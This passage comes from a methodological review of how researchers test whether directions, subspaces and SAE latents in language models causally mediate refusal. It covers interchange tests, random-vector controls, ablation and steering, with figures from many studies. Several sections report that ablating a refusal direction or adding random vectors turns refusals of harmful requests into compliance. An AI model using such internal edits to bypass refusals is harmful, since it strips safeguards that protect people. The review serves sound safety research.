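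Researchers still disagree about what counts as a real mechanism. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary inputs also vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction will usually include some of that variation, and a successful swap still shows something real about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that one can rotate the toy's hidden layer so that the illusory direction replaces h₃, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out. They think cancellation is unlikely to be the general explanation, since their argument predicts an illusory direction in almost any MLP between two communicating components. Their caution seems justified for claims about how a model ordinarily refuses, because a route that is inactive on ordinary runs can't explain those refusals.

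### Is the residual stream safer?

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because, at a given token, everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through it. They also found no direction in the stream that was disconnected from all later components, whereas three quarters of the MLP's hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output by construction.

The stream offers less protection than this suggests. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammar rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". They searched the stream of Pythia-1B, a small language model, for a variable that implements the rule. Swapping the variable they found changed the verb as the rule predicts, even on held-out sentences. One direction in the stream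 represents gender and another controls whether the model produces "is" or "are", and the search had combined the two. Unlike the dormant value in the toy network, both directions can be active on ordinary text.

Their search used a slightly more flexible map than distributed alignment search does, one that also stretches and mixes two of the coordinates after the rotation. Plain rotations had some effect on the verb but couldn't align the invented rule consistently. The authors prove that a linear map of this general kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, even if the two directions are perpendicular. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Harmfulness and refusal are an obvious candidate pair for a spurious link of this kind, and the link would look plausible because the two are related, unlike gender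 and verb number.

### When the map may be any function

The maps so far have been linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from network to causal model may be any invertible function. They prove that any causal model then fits any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
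- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own place.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The theorem relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If each state corresponds to only one input, a sufficiently complex map can act like a lookup table that sends every swapped state to one that produces the predicted output. The paper describes this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

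In practice, non-linear maps can produce high interchange accuracy even when a model can't do the task. The tests used Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with the two names, with a causal model that records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, accuracy reached 100% on models with random, untrained weights. It was also high on the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. Because these models have no mechanism for the task, such a score can't be evidence of one.

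One response is to restrict the map, for example by making it linear. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only a linear map, citing this result. But networks may store some variables non-linearly, and a linear search would miss those. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow.

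The other response is to require the maps to generalise, but the result depends on the test data. The non-linear maps worked on ordinary held-out sentences but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. For refusal, holding out reworded versions of the same harmful requests would therefore be a weak test, and holding out whole topics would be a stronger one.

### States that no input produces

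An interchange copies natural values, but they can combine into an unnatural state. Suppose all the states for one class of input lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustive swapping of this kind produces states outside the natural region for almost any shape of region. They also measured the distance between edited and natural states for three common methods: adding a mean difference, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of distributed alignment search. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

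Such a state can produce the predicted answer by the wrong route. In an example by Grant and colleagues, class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read a state (a, b, c, d):

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if any unit is above zero. The first A state activates u₁, the second activates u₂, and no natural state activates u₃. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to "A", but only because u₃ is now 0.5. If A stood for refusal, this would be the edit that Arditi and colleagues used to induce refusal, which adds the unscaled mean difference. Here it would work through a unit that no ordinary refusal involves. On the second B state, the same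 edit works through u₁, as ordinary A answers can. One edit can therefore work through the usual mechanism on some prompts and an unusual one on others.

Divergence is harmless if the later layers don't depend on it. For example, if they use only the sign of some value, swapping a large positive number for a small one may create a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same and is computed in the usual way. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A result from an unnatural state may be acceptable evidence that a direction affects the output but poor evidence about the units in between. Divergence may also cause problems only in certain contexts. In an extension of their example, the edited state gives the expected answer until a context value passes 0.75. The network then outputs a third class, which natural states would trigger only above 1.

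They propose adding a penalty to the search that pulls each swapped state towards the average natural state with the same variable values. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, searches with less divergence also transferred better to classes they had not seen. The authors warn that smaller distances don't guarantee that hidden routes are gone. For example, Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that a swap like the one in the invented grammar rule may produce a state that the model does reach, but from other inputs.

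### Two searches for the carry in addition

A failed interchange test is also hard to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in multi-digit addition, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column's sum exceeds 9. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at an early stage of its post-training and at the final one, using pairs of four-digit problems chosen so that swapping the carry into one column should change exactly one digit of the answer. Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing the layer and the best run, and 64 for the final test.

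| | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the learned subspace, of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Interchange accuracy on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Interchange accuracy on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Held-out pairs with all other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The search used about half of the residual stream and still produced the predicted answer on only 1 of 64 held-out pairs at the early checkpoint and 8 of 64 at the final one. Accuracy was already very low on the tuning pairs, so the search hadn't found a subspace that worked there either. We can't tell from these figures whether it had overfit by memorising its training pairs or had found nothing at all.

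Probes could read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the commoner value. So some carry information was present. Dalton also tried pushing the state along the probe's direction, which did no better than random directions of the same size, and copying whole states across eight tokens, which never gave the full predicted answer. As Dalton points out, the model may spread the carry over more tokens or store it non-linearly, or the search may have looked in the wrong place. The model may also not add column by column, in which case there is no such variable to find. (A failure on one arithmetic variable needn't extend to others. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports "moderate causal control" from a 32-dimensional numerical subspace, with separate pairs for training and testing.)

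Sutter, Yao and colleagues, by contrast, used their more flexible linear map to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B that passed the interchange test on held-out problems. They then deleted the two dimensions involved. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after deleting random pairs of dimensions. They acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, but the result is still strong evidence that the model was adding without the variable, even though the variable had passed the interchange test.

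### Finding the inputs where the claim holds

Most real scores fall between these extremes, and an average of 78% could mean that the causal model is roughly right everywhere or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to tell which. They keep only the inputs that the network gets right and propose a location in the network. They link two inputs if swaps there in both directions give the predicted result, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. To check that the grouping isn't an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

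One experiment did this with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to evaluate "(p and q) or s", where p, q and s are each true half the time. One location scored about 0.78 when tested as the place where the model stores the final answer. But the well-behaved group consisted mostly of inputs on which "p and q" is false, so the answer is simply s. The location held s, not the answer. Arithmetic supports this reading. If p, q and s are independent, a location that held s perfectly would match the predicted answer on 13 of 16 input pairs, or 81%.

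A refusal study could use the same method to learn that a "harm" direction works for, say, requests about weapons but not requests about private information. Each group would need both harmful and harmless prompts, because a group with only one kind passes the test trivially, as same-label pairs do. In the logic task, for example, the remaining inputs also formed a consistent group, but "p and q" is true for all of them, so the answer is always "true".

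### What a refusal test needs

The researcher should restrict the map before running the test. Limiting it to one direction in the residual stream, or a handful, gives a search far fewer ways to make swaps succeed than allowing half of the stream or a non-linear function. A difference-in-means direction restricts the map further, because it is not optimised to make swaps succeed. With a restricted map, however, a negative result may only mean that the model stores harm in some other form.

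The held-out prompts need to cover new topics, because both the non-linear maps and the invented grammar rule passed tests that used new samples of the same material. Reporting accuracy separately for the training, tuning and held-out pairs would show where a failure begins. The researcher should also state which kinds of prompt the claim applies to, as Joshi and colleagues ask.

Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal a spurious link that generalises, so the researcher also needs a control task that runs the same search for a variable the model has no reason to use. For example, the researcher could take only harmless requests, label them by whether they concern plants, and train the search to make the model refuse when the source is about plants. The unedited model helps with all of these requests, so any success comes from linking a topic that can be read from the activations to a direction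 that triggers refusal. Suppose the search scores 85% for harm on held-out pairs with different labels. If it scores 30% for plants on such pairs, the harm result is some evidence for the claimed mechanism, but if it scores 80%, most of the 85% could have come from the search itself.

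## Telling the effect of direction from the effect of size

Most published edits to refusal push the model's state along a direction or delete part of it, without a source prompt to determine how far the state should move. A long enough push in almost any direction can change whether a model refuses, so a researcher has to find out whether the direction mattered before asking whether the edit engages the model's own mechanism. The usual checks, each of which detects only some size effects, are random vectors of the same length, a reversed sign, a range of strengths, an edit that preserves the state's length, and a comparison with natural values.

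### How length alone can change refusal

Many current models, including the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, rescale the residual stream before each attention step and each MLP. The operation is called RMSNorm. For a state x of d numbers,

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x),  rms(x) = |x| / √d

where g is a learned list of scale factors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling x leaves the result unchanged, so the next component reads the state's direction and not its length. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that the effect of a push h + αr on that component therefore depends only on its length relative to the state, α/|h|, and on the angle between the two. As α grows, the component reads something closer and closer to r alone.

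Now suppose the push is random. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, with any given direction, so it is almost perpendicular both to the state and to the refusal direction. Adding a random vector c times as long as the state multiplies the state's length by √(1 + c²), and RMSNorm then shrinks all of the state's original readings by the same factor. With c = 0.75 the factor is 1.25, which leaves 80% of each reading. If the refusal reading started at 0.36 of the state's length, the average Kazei measured for one model's refusals, it would fall to 0.29, while the random vector itself would typically add or subtract only about 0.01. A prompt that only just triggers refusal might then get an answer, even though the push barely touched the refusal direction. (This is a simplified account, since later layers also respond to whatever the random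 vector adds.)

### What random pushes do to refusal

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors at one layer and tested the models on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unedited models declined. Each vector's length was c times the average length of the states at that layer. A judge model marked each reply safe or unsafe, counting incoherent replies as safe so that they could not inflate the result. Compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. These figures come from the February 2026 version, and older summaries give 2–27%.

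They compared settings on a single request, using 1,000 random vectors. Llama 3.1 8B needed a steering strength of c = 2 to reach 18% compliance, while Falcon3-7B peaked at 3% with c = 0.75 and became incoherent at higher strengths. For the full set of requests, they chose strengths that left general ability almost intact. At c = 0.75, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell by less than 1%. Random vectors still produced compliance on 4.6% of attempts at that strength, and on 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B at c = 0.5. So a good score on a general test doesn't rule out an effect of vector size on refusal.

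SAE latents produced the same 4.6% compliance in Llama as random vectors, but this doesn't show that the two are equivalent. The researchers applied the random vectors at half depth and the latents at layer 19 of 32, and random vectors have less effect in late layers. In the single-request test, which used the same layer and strength for both, latents scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher. Latents that lowered refusal had near-zero cosine similarity with a known refusal direction, so they can't have worked mainly by subtracting it. They could still have weakened refusal through the shrinkage described above or through their effects on later layers.

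Korznikov and colleagues also report that 817 of 1,000 latents turned at least one of the 100 refusals into compliance. This adds little to the 4.6% success rate, though it sounds more alarming. If every attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, about 99% of latents would succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

A baseline of a few percent could plausibly explain the effect of an edit that removes 5% of refusals, but it is too small to explain the effect of one that removes nearly all of them.

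### Matching the control to the edit

The standard control is to add a random vector of exactly the same length as the edit. Srivastav (2026) did this in *Steering the Language Axis* while steering a small Qwen model from English to Chinese. The language direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random vector.

For ablation, researchers often ablate a random direction instead. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Risk and Refusal*, a study of how models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be a safety failure. They computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm, and tested it on 100 new harmful instructions. Phi-4-mini refused 95% of them before the ablation and 12% after it, while Llama 3.1 8B went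 from 87% to 2%. When a random direction was ablated, the models refused 94% and 89%, respectively.

Ablating the chosen direction and ablating a random one differ in size as well as direction. Ablation moves a state by the length of the state's component along the ablated direction. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, that is typically 1.6% of the state's length, so we would expect a random ablation to do little in any model. Ablating a direction whose cosine with the state is 0.36 would move it by 36% of its length. A matched control would measure how far the real ablation moves each state and add a random vector of that length.

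Goel and colleagues also ran a comparison that does match the sizes. Adding clinician-written response guidance to the prompt made the models refuse less and lowered the reading along the refusal direction by an average of g. The researchers then removed the guidance and subtracted g directly. The table gives refusal rates on a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the models had refused. "Any refusal" also counts replies that only refer the person elsewhere or offer generic sympathy.

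| Edit | Phi: any refusal | Phi: explicit refusal | Llama: any refusal | Llama: explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 19.7% | 34.0% | 18.6% |
| Subtract g along the refusal direction | 15.2% | 3.7% | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Random shift of the same length | 32.8% | 21.2% | 31.7% | 7.7% |

In Phi, the direction clearly matters. In Llama, the random shift removed explicit refusals almost as well as the refusal direction did, but it hardly changed the total number of refusals. It seems to have replaced explicit refusals with referrals or generic sympathy, which also count towards the total. Searching replies only for "I can't help" would therefore suggest that the size of the shift caused nearly all of the effect in Llama, while counting every kind of refusal would suggest that direction caused most of it.

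The number of random vectors matters too. When Goel and colleagues repeated the Phi test at layer 21, the random shift lowered the total to 24.0%, not far from the 18.7% for the refusal direction. One random vector can't show whether such a result is typical. If a named direction were no different from random ones, it would still beat all of them one time in four when compared with three, and one time in 20 when compared with 19.

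### Keeping the state's length fixed

Directional ablation shortens the state. One can restore the original length by rescaling what remains:

x′ = ρ(x − (x·r)r),  ρ = |x| / |x − (x·r)r|

In the earlier example, ablation changes the harmful state (7, 2) to (1.56, −2.08), reducing its length from 7.28 to 2.6. Multiplying by ρ = 2.8 gives (4.37, −5.82), which restores the length but also makes the part perpendicular to r larger by a factor of 2.8. In a real model the factor is usually much closer to 1. For example, it is 1.07 when the cosine between the state and r is 0.36.

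In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) used this edit on models that answer spoken requests. They measured refusal by a margin, the log ratio of the total probability of typical refusal openings to that of typical compliant ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin on new categories of harmful request from 6.85 to −0.25. Ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02. Adding each prompt's original reading back after the ablation restored 95% of the lost margin, while a random coordinate restored none.

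The random ablations have the same size problem as before, because rescaling equalises the lengths of the edited states but not how far they move. Foo and Lee's addition test is more convincing on this point. Adding the mean difference between harmful and benign states, at its natural length, raised the margin on benign prompts by 7.24, while the random control lowered it by 0.24. However, a change in margin does not always change the reply. Ablation turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5's, even though DeSTA2.5's margin fell by 6.03.

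In a model with RMSNorm, preserving the length also doesn't affect the next component directly. RMSNorm rescales the ablated state anyway, so the component gets the same input with or without ρ. The difference appears only later, because a longer state gives later layers' additions less relative weight.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotated states within a plane, which preserves their length. The plane contained a refusal direction, and as the angle changed, the models went from refusing to complying and back. As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated states in planes spanned by two random directions. This had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, refusal changed erratically and the replies were often incoherent.

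These random rotations are also small edits. In 4,096 dimensions, a state's component in a random plane is typically about 2.2% of its length, so even a half-turn moves the state by only about 4.4% of its length. The edits could add up, since the method rotates states before every attention step and MLP. The five null results are reassuring about rotation as a method, but they provide little evidence about what a large push in an arbitrary direction would do. Rotating a state by a large angle within a plane that contains most of it would preserve its length but still disrupt it badly.

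### Why random vectors may be too weak a comparison

Even a random vector of the same length as the steering vector may be too weak a control. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, but a vector drawn uniformly from all directions doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose 100 of 4,096 dimensions carry most of the variation that later layers respond to. A random vector has only about √(100/4,096), or 16%, of its length in those dimensions. The difference in mean activations between any two groups of real prompts could lie almost entirely within them. It would then have a larger effect than the random vector even if it had nothing to do with harm.

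Foo and Lee tested this by fitting directions to the difference between two sets of benign prompts. Ablating these directions changed the refusal margin by 0.47 on average over eight splits and by 1.89 at most, while random directions changed it by at most 0.02. Foo and Lee had specified the check in advance and describe its outcome as ambiguous. The harm direction's change of −7.10 is still far larger. But their harmful prompts were ordinary commands, while the benign ones came from templates, so the harm direction could also reflect the form of the prompt. Refitting the direction on naturally written benign prompts shrank the change to −1.79. This is still far larger than the effect of random directions, but no larger than the biggest effect of a direction fitted only to benign prompts.

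Control vectors should be derived from real activations where possible. They can be differences between two benign sets, directions computed after shuffling the harmful and harmless labels, or random vectors with the same pattern of variation as the activations. These controls can make the tested direction's specific effect look too small, since a difference between two benign sets might happen to include something the model uses to refuse. Even a realistic random control does not test for off-target effects.

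### Reversing the push

If only the length of a push matters, then αr and −αr should have similar effects. If the direction matters, their effects should usually differ, often with one push raising refusal and the other lowering it.

Kazei ran this test on knowledge abstention in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that sometimes declines a factual question and sometimes makes up an answer. The test used 30 questions that the model declined and 30 for which it made up an answer, and steered the model once, at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer.

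| Push, relative to the state's length | Wrong answers that became refusals | Refusals that stayed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 10% | 17% |
| −0.3 | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| +0.3 | 13% | 100% |
| +0.9 | 30% | 100% |
| +1.8 | 30% | 100% |

The effect here depends on the sign of the push. Tests with three random directions and one computed from shuffled labels also suggest that direction matters, since pushes of 0.3 times the state's length left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place. At 1.2 times the state's length, though, one of the random directions turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers. The 10% in the top row also looks like an effect of size, since a push away from refusal shouldn't create refusals.

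A direction that separates correct from incorrect answers behaved differently. A push of 3,000 units with either sign corrected 17% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17% to 20% of the correct ones. Across all strengths, the corrections came from only 10 of the 30 questions, and one question flipped under every push. Kazei found that the model had nearly got these questions right before any push, so almost any disturbance could change the answer. Refusal studies should check whether the same few borderline prompts flip under every vector. If they do, the flips are better evidence about those prompts than about any direction.

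Testing a push with only one sign can give misleading support for a direction, as Llama 3.2 3B shows. A push of +300 along its refusal direction turned 75% of wrong answers into refusals, up from none, and a push of −300 turned 83% of them into refusals. Both pushes were about eight times as long as the state, and neither produced the model's usual refusal openings. The percentages are rough because there were only 12 questions, but the effect plainly comes from the size of the push.

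The average of the changes under the two signs estimates the effect of size, and half the difference between them estimates the effect of direction. For Llama these are +79 and −4 percentage points. The method is unreliable near 0% or 100%. Qwen's refusals stayed at 100% under +0.3 and fell to 40% under −0.3, so the calculation attributes −30 points to size, but only because a rate of 100% can't rise. A log-odds score avoids this ceiling. Reversing the sign also can't detect an off-target effect that depends on sign, and a feature that is never negative on ordinary inputs may have no meaningful reverse.

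Passing these controls also doesn't show what the direction does. Kazei trained another vector only to make typical opening words such as "As" more likely. At 0.21 times the state's length, it produced a refusal opening on 97% of wrong answers outside its training set, compared with 29% for the original direction. Forcing replies to begin with "As", with no internal edit, produced refusals on 37% of the 30 wrong answers, about as many as the pushes did. The original direction seems to act mainly by selecting an opening phrase, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff", after which most replies still give an answer. This effect does depend on the direction, but it is much narrower than a decision to abstain.

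### Sweeping the strength and comparing with natural values

Testing only one steering strength can't show whether refusal changes before or after the model starts to break down. Goel and colleagues added their refusal direction at three strengths while the prompt contained the clinicians' guidance, which had almost eliminated refusals. They counted a reply as degenerate if it was highly repetitive or contained too few ordinary words.

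| Strength | Phi: any refusal | Phi: degenerate | Llama: any refusal | Llama: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 94.5% | 62.5% | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5, random | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.75, random | 1.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rise to 44.5% in Phi is good evidence for an effect of direction because the text was still normal. The rise to 94.5% is much weaker evidence because at least 57% of all replies at that strength were both refusals and degenerate. In the last row, a random control vector of the same length made only 5.0% of Phi's replies degenerate, so matching the vectors' length did not make them equally disruptive.

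An effect caused by the size of the push often rises with strength and then falls as the text breaks down, but it can also rise smoothly. Under RMSNorm, as the push grows, the next component's input becomes almost entirely r, so the behaviour levels off at whatever r produces by itself. Kazei's first sweep on Gemma 2 2B used pushes of 6 to 25 times the state's length, and the share of wrong answers that became refusals fell from 87% to 57% as the strength increased. A second run is considerably more informative, despite its smaller effect. With a push of 0.31 times the state's length, 30% of wrong answers became refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for two random directions.

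The state's length is a convenient unit, but it doesn't show which values are normal for the feature. We can estimate those from Kazei's Qwen experiment, where states averaged 1,640 in length and their average cosines with the refusal direction were 0.36 for refusals and 0.10 for wrong answers. That gives readings of about 590 and 164. A push of 500 takes the average wrong answer to 664, slightly above an ordinary refusal. It raised the share of refusal openings from 10% to 50%, but only 13% of the replies became refusals. The push of 1,500 turned 30% of the replies into refusals, but it took the reading to 1,664, or 2.8 times that of an ordinary refusal.

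Natural-sized values of this feature affect the model's opening words, but most of the wrong answers don't turn into refusals. The comparison covers only one direction. A wrong answer with a feature value typical of refusals still differs from a real refusal in the rest of the model's internal state, and that combination may never occur naturally.

### Steered states that match no prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered state. Text is discrete, so the possible prompts form a countable list, and each prompt produces only one state at each token. The space of possible states is continuous, and steering would have to land exactly on one of the points that prompts can reach.

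The proof compares the state of a steered prompt with that of any prompt that might reproduce it. The squared distance between the two states is a function of the model's weights. For common choices of MLP function, it is real-analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so randomly drawn weights have probability zero of producing a match. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. They use an earlier result about training to extend this to trained models.

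The theorem covers both random vectors and differences in means, even though the latter depend on the same weights. Setting the vector to the exact difference between two prompts' states would force a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

The researchers checked this on three models with up to about a billion parameters, using ten prompts for a refusal vector and ten for a persona vector. A search program tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that reproduced the recorded state. It recovered the original prompts from unedited states but failed at the first token on every steered state. When the researchers instead took the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and running that prompt gave the unsteered reply.

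Given the theorem, making a model comply by steering it doesn't show that some prompt would too. The theorem doesn't rule out steering engaging the model's natural mechanism, because that doesn't require exactly matching a state that a prompt produces. The theorem applies equally to a push a billionth as long, which would also miss every prompt's state but leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. Ordinary interchange interventions also usually create states that no single prompt produces. The theorem doesn't cover the limited precision with which computers store numbers, although a test on a heavily compressed model gave similar results.

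To judge the mechanism, we need to know whether the steered state is close enough to natural ones for the later layers to process it as usual. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, and their search results don't settle the question. The steered state was closest to the original prompt, yet the model replied differently, so overall distance is a poor guide to refusal, probably because most of it reflects which words the prompt contains. They also found that long prompts which lowered refusal by other means moved states further from the steered ones. But a long prefix changes much besides refusal, so we would expect that distance to grow even if both methods acted on the same variable.

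A more useful test would compare steered harmless prompts with prompts the model refuses without steering. The researcher would measure the distance from each steered state to the nearest natural refusal and compare it with the usual distance between natural refusals, preferably using only directions that affect later layers. A much larger distance would be evidence against mechanism transfer, though not decisive, since the difference may not affect later layers. A distance within the usual range would make mechanism transfer more plausible. The researcher would still have to check which later components respond, because Grant and colleagues' example of a hidden unit shows that even a modest departure from natural states can activate a route that no ordinary refusal uses.

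## What else changes when a safety feature is steered

Even if random-vector controls show that the direction of an edit matters, the edit may have changed more than the intended feature. An edit has an off-target effect if it changes a variable that should stay the same under the claimed causal model. In the chain X → H → R → Y, setting H should change R and whether the reply is a refusal, but not the topic of the request or the model's ability to add numbers, because no arrow runs from H to either.

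Whether an effect is off-target depends on the claim being tested. If a researcher sets H to "harmful" on a harmless prompt and the language model refuses, the over-refusal is a nuisance to the user, but the causal model predicts it. If the language model also gets worse at addition, the intervention has also changed something outside the causal model.

Steering a safety feature can also change some other variable, Z. This off-target effect is a by-product if the edit changes refusal through H and R, and Z has no influence on refusal. For example, the replies might become more formal. The effect is a detour if the change in Z makes the model refuse. For example, the edit might garble the model's reading of requests, causing it to decline them. Both matter to anyone deploying the steered model, but only a detour undermines the claim that refusals rose because H did.

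The researcher can test whether Z carries the effect or is a by-product by rerunning the steered model with Z held at its value from the unedited run. Suppose steering raises refusals from 10% to 50%. If the rate is still 48% with Z held, Z was a by-product. If it falls to 15%, most of the effect went through Z. This test only works if Z isn't a step on the claimed route, because holding such a step, like R, at its unedited value would also remove the extra refusals.

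### Cause and isolation scores

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures off-target effects by using interchange interventions to test whether a feature carries one attribute of an entity and no others. For example, if a feature holds only a city's continent, copying its value from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". Copying the same value into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

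They score the two requirements separately and then average them:

Cause = share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value

Iso = share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

The table gives Disentangle scores for Llama-2 7B at the best layer for each method, averaged within each type of entity over its attributes.

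| What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompt wording |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, trained for isolation as well | 60.1% | 65.6% |

On prompts that the model answers correctly, a swap with no effect has an Iso of 1 and a Cause of about 0, so its average is about 50%. The SAE latents scored slightly below that baseline. The separate Iso and Cause scores are more informative than their average.

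Ordinary distributed alignment search trains only for Cause, and the continent feature it found also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding an isolation term to the loss removed most of these side effects. But no method could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself doesn't represent these attributes separately. Harmfulness and alarming vocabulary could be a similar pair in some models. If so, no edit at the steered location would change one without changing the other.

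For refusal, Cause is the interchange accuracy on pairs with different labels. To measure Iso, the researcher keeps the same swap and asks about things that H shouldn't affect, such as the request's topic or language. The model might refuse these questions too, so it is safer to compare the probabilities of two fixed answers. The Iso score should exclude properties that follow from H in the causal model, such as a warning in the reply.

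Suppose a swap scores 0.60 for Cause and keeps the topic 95% of the time, the language 100% and the perceived tone of the request 45%. Iso is then 0.80 and Disentangle is 0.70. Neither score shows that the swap changes the tone more than half the time. Reporting each attribute separately would show this, and the researcher could then hold tone fixed to test whether the swap affects refusal by changing the tone. Iso can't detect changes in attributes that the researcher didn't test.

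### What amplifying a refusal latent does to safe inputs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured side effects on inputs unrelated to refusal. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, and these became the candidates. They then clamped candidates to 12, tested them on 250 prompts, and chose the latent that raised refusals most consistently. They say that a latent "mediates" refusal if intervening on it reliably changes refusal, which doesn't require that the model normally uses the latent when it refuses.

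| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unsafe Wild Guard prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusals, safe Wild Guard prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refusals, safe XSTest prompts | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

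The steered model lost these benchmark points by giving wrong answers, and O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals. It got more questions wrong in every MMLU subject area and chose option C much more often than the other options. Imperfect reconstruction by the SAE doesn't explain the losses, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back before passing the state on.

The model refused none of the benchmark questions, which is a problem for the simplest causal claim, that H alone determines R. If clamping this latent set H to "harmful", the model should have refused the mathematics questions too. It did refuse most of the safe Wild Guard prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones. The latent may therefore raise refusal only when something else in the prompt already makes refusal more likely.

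The MMLU and refusal figures don't settle whether steering causes refusals by damaging the model's general abilities. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 lowered the MMLU score by 23 points, more than twice the loss up to that point, but raised refusals of unsafe prompts by only 5 points. That small rise is weak evidence against general damage as the cause, because refusals were already at 91% and had little room to rise. On safe prompts, where there was room, refusals rose by another 28 points.

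O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a latent that makes the model bring up Western philosophy could lower benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying a refusal latent, so the loss isn't specific to safety features. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal latent raised refusals on unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

### A study in which general ability held up

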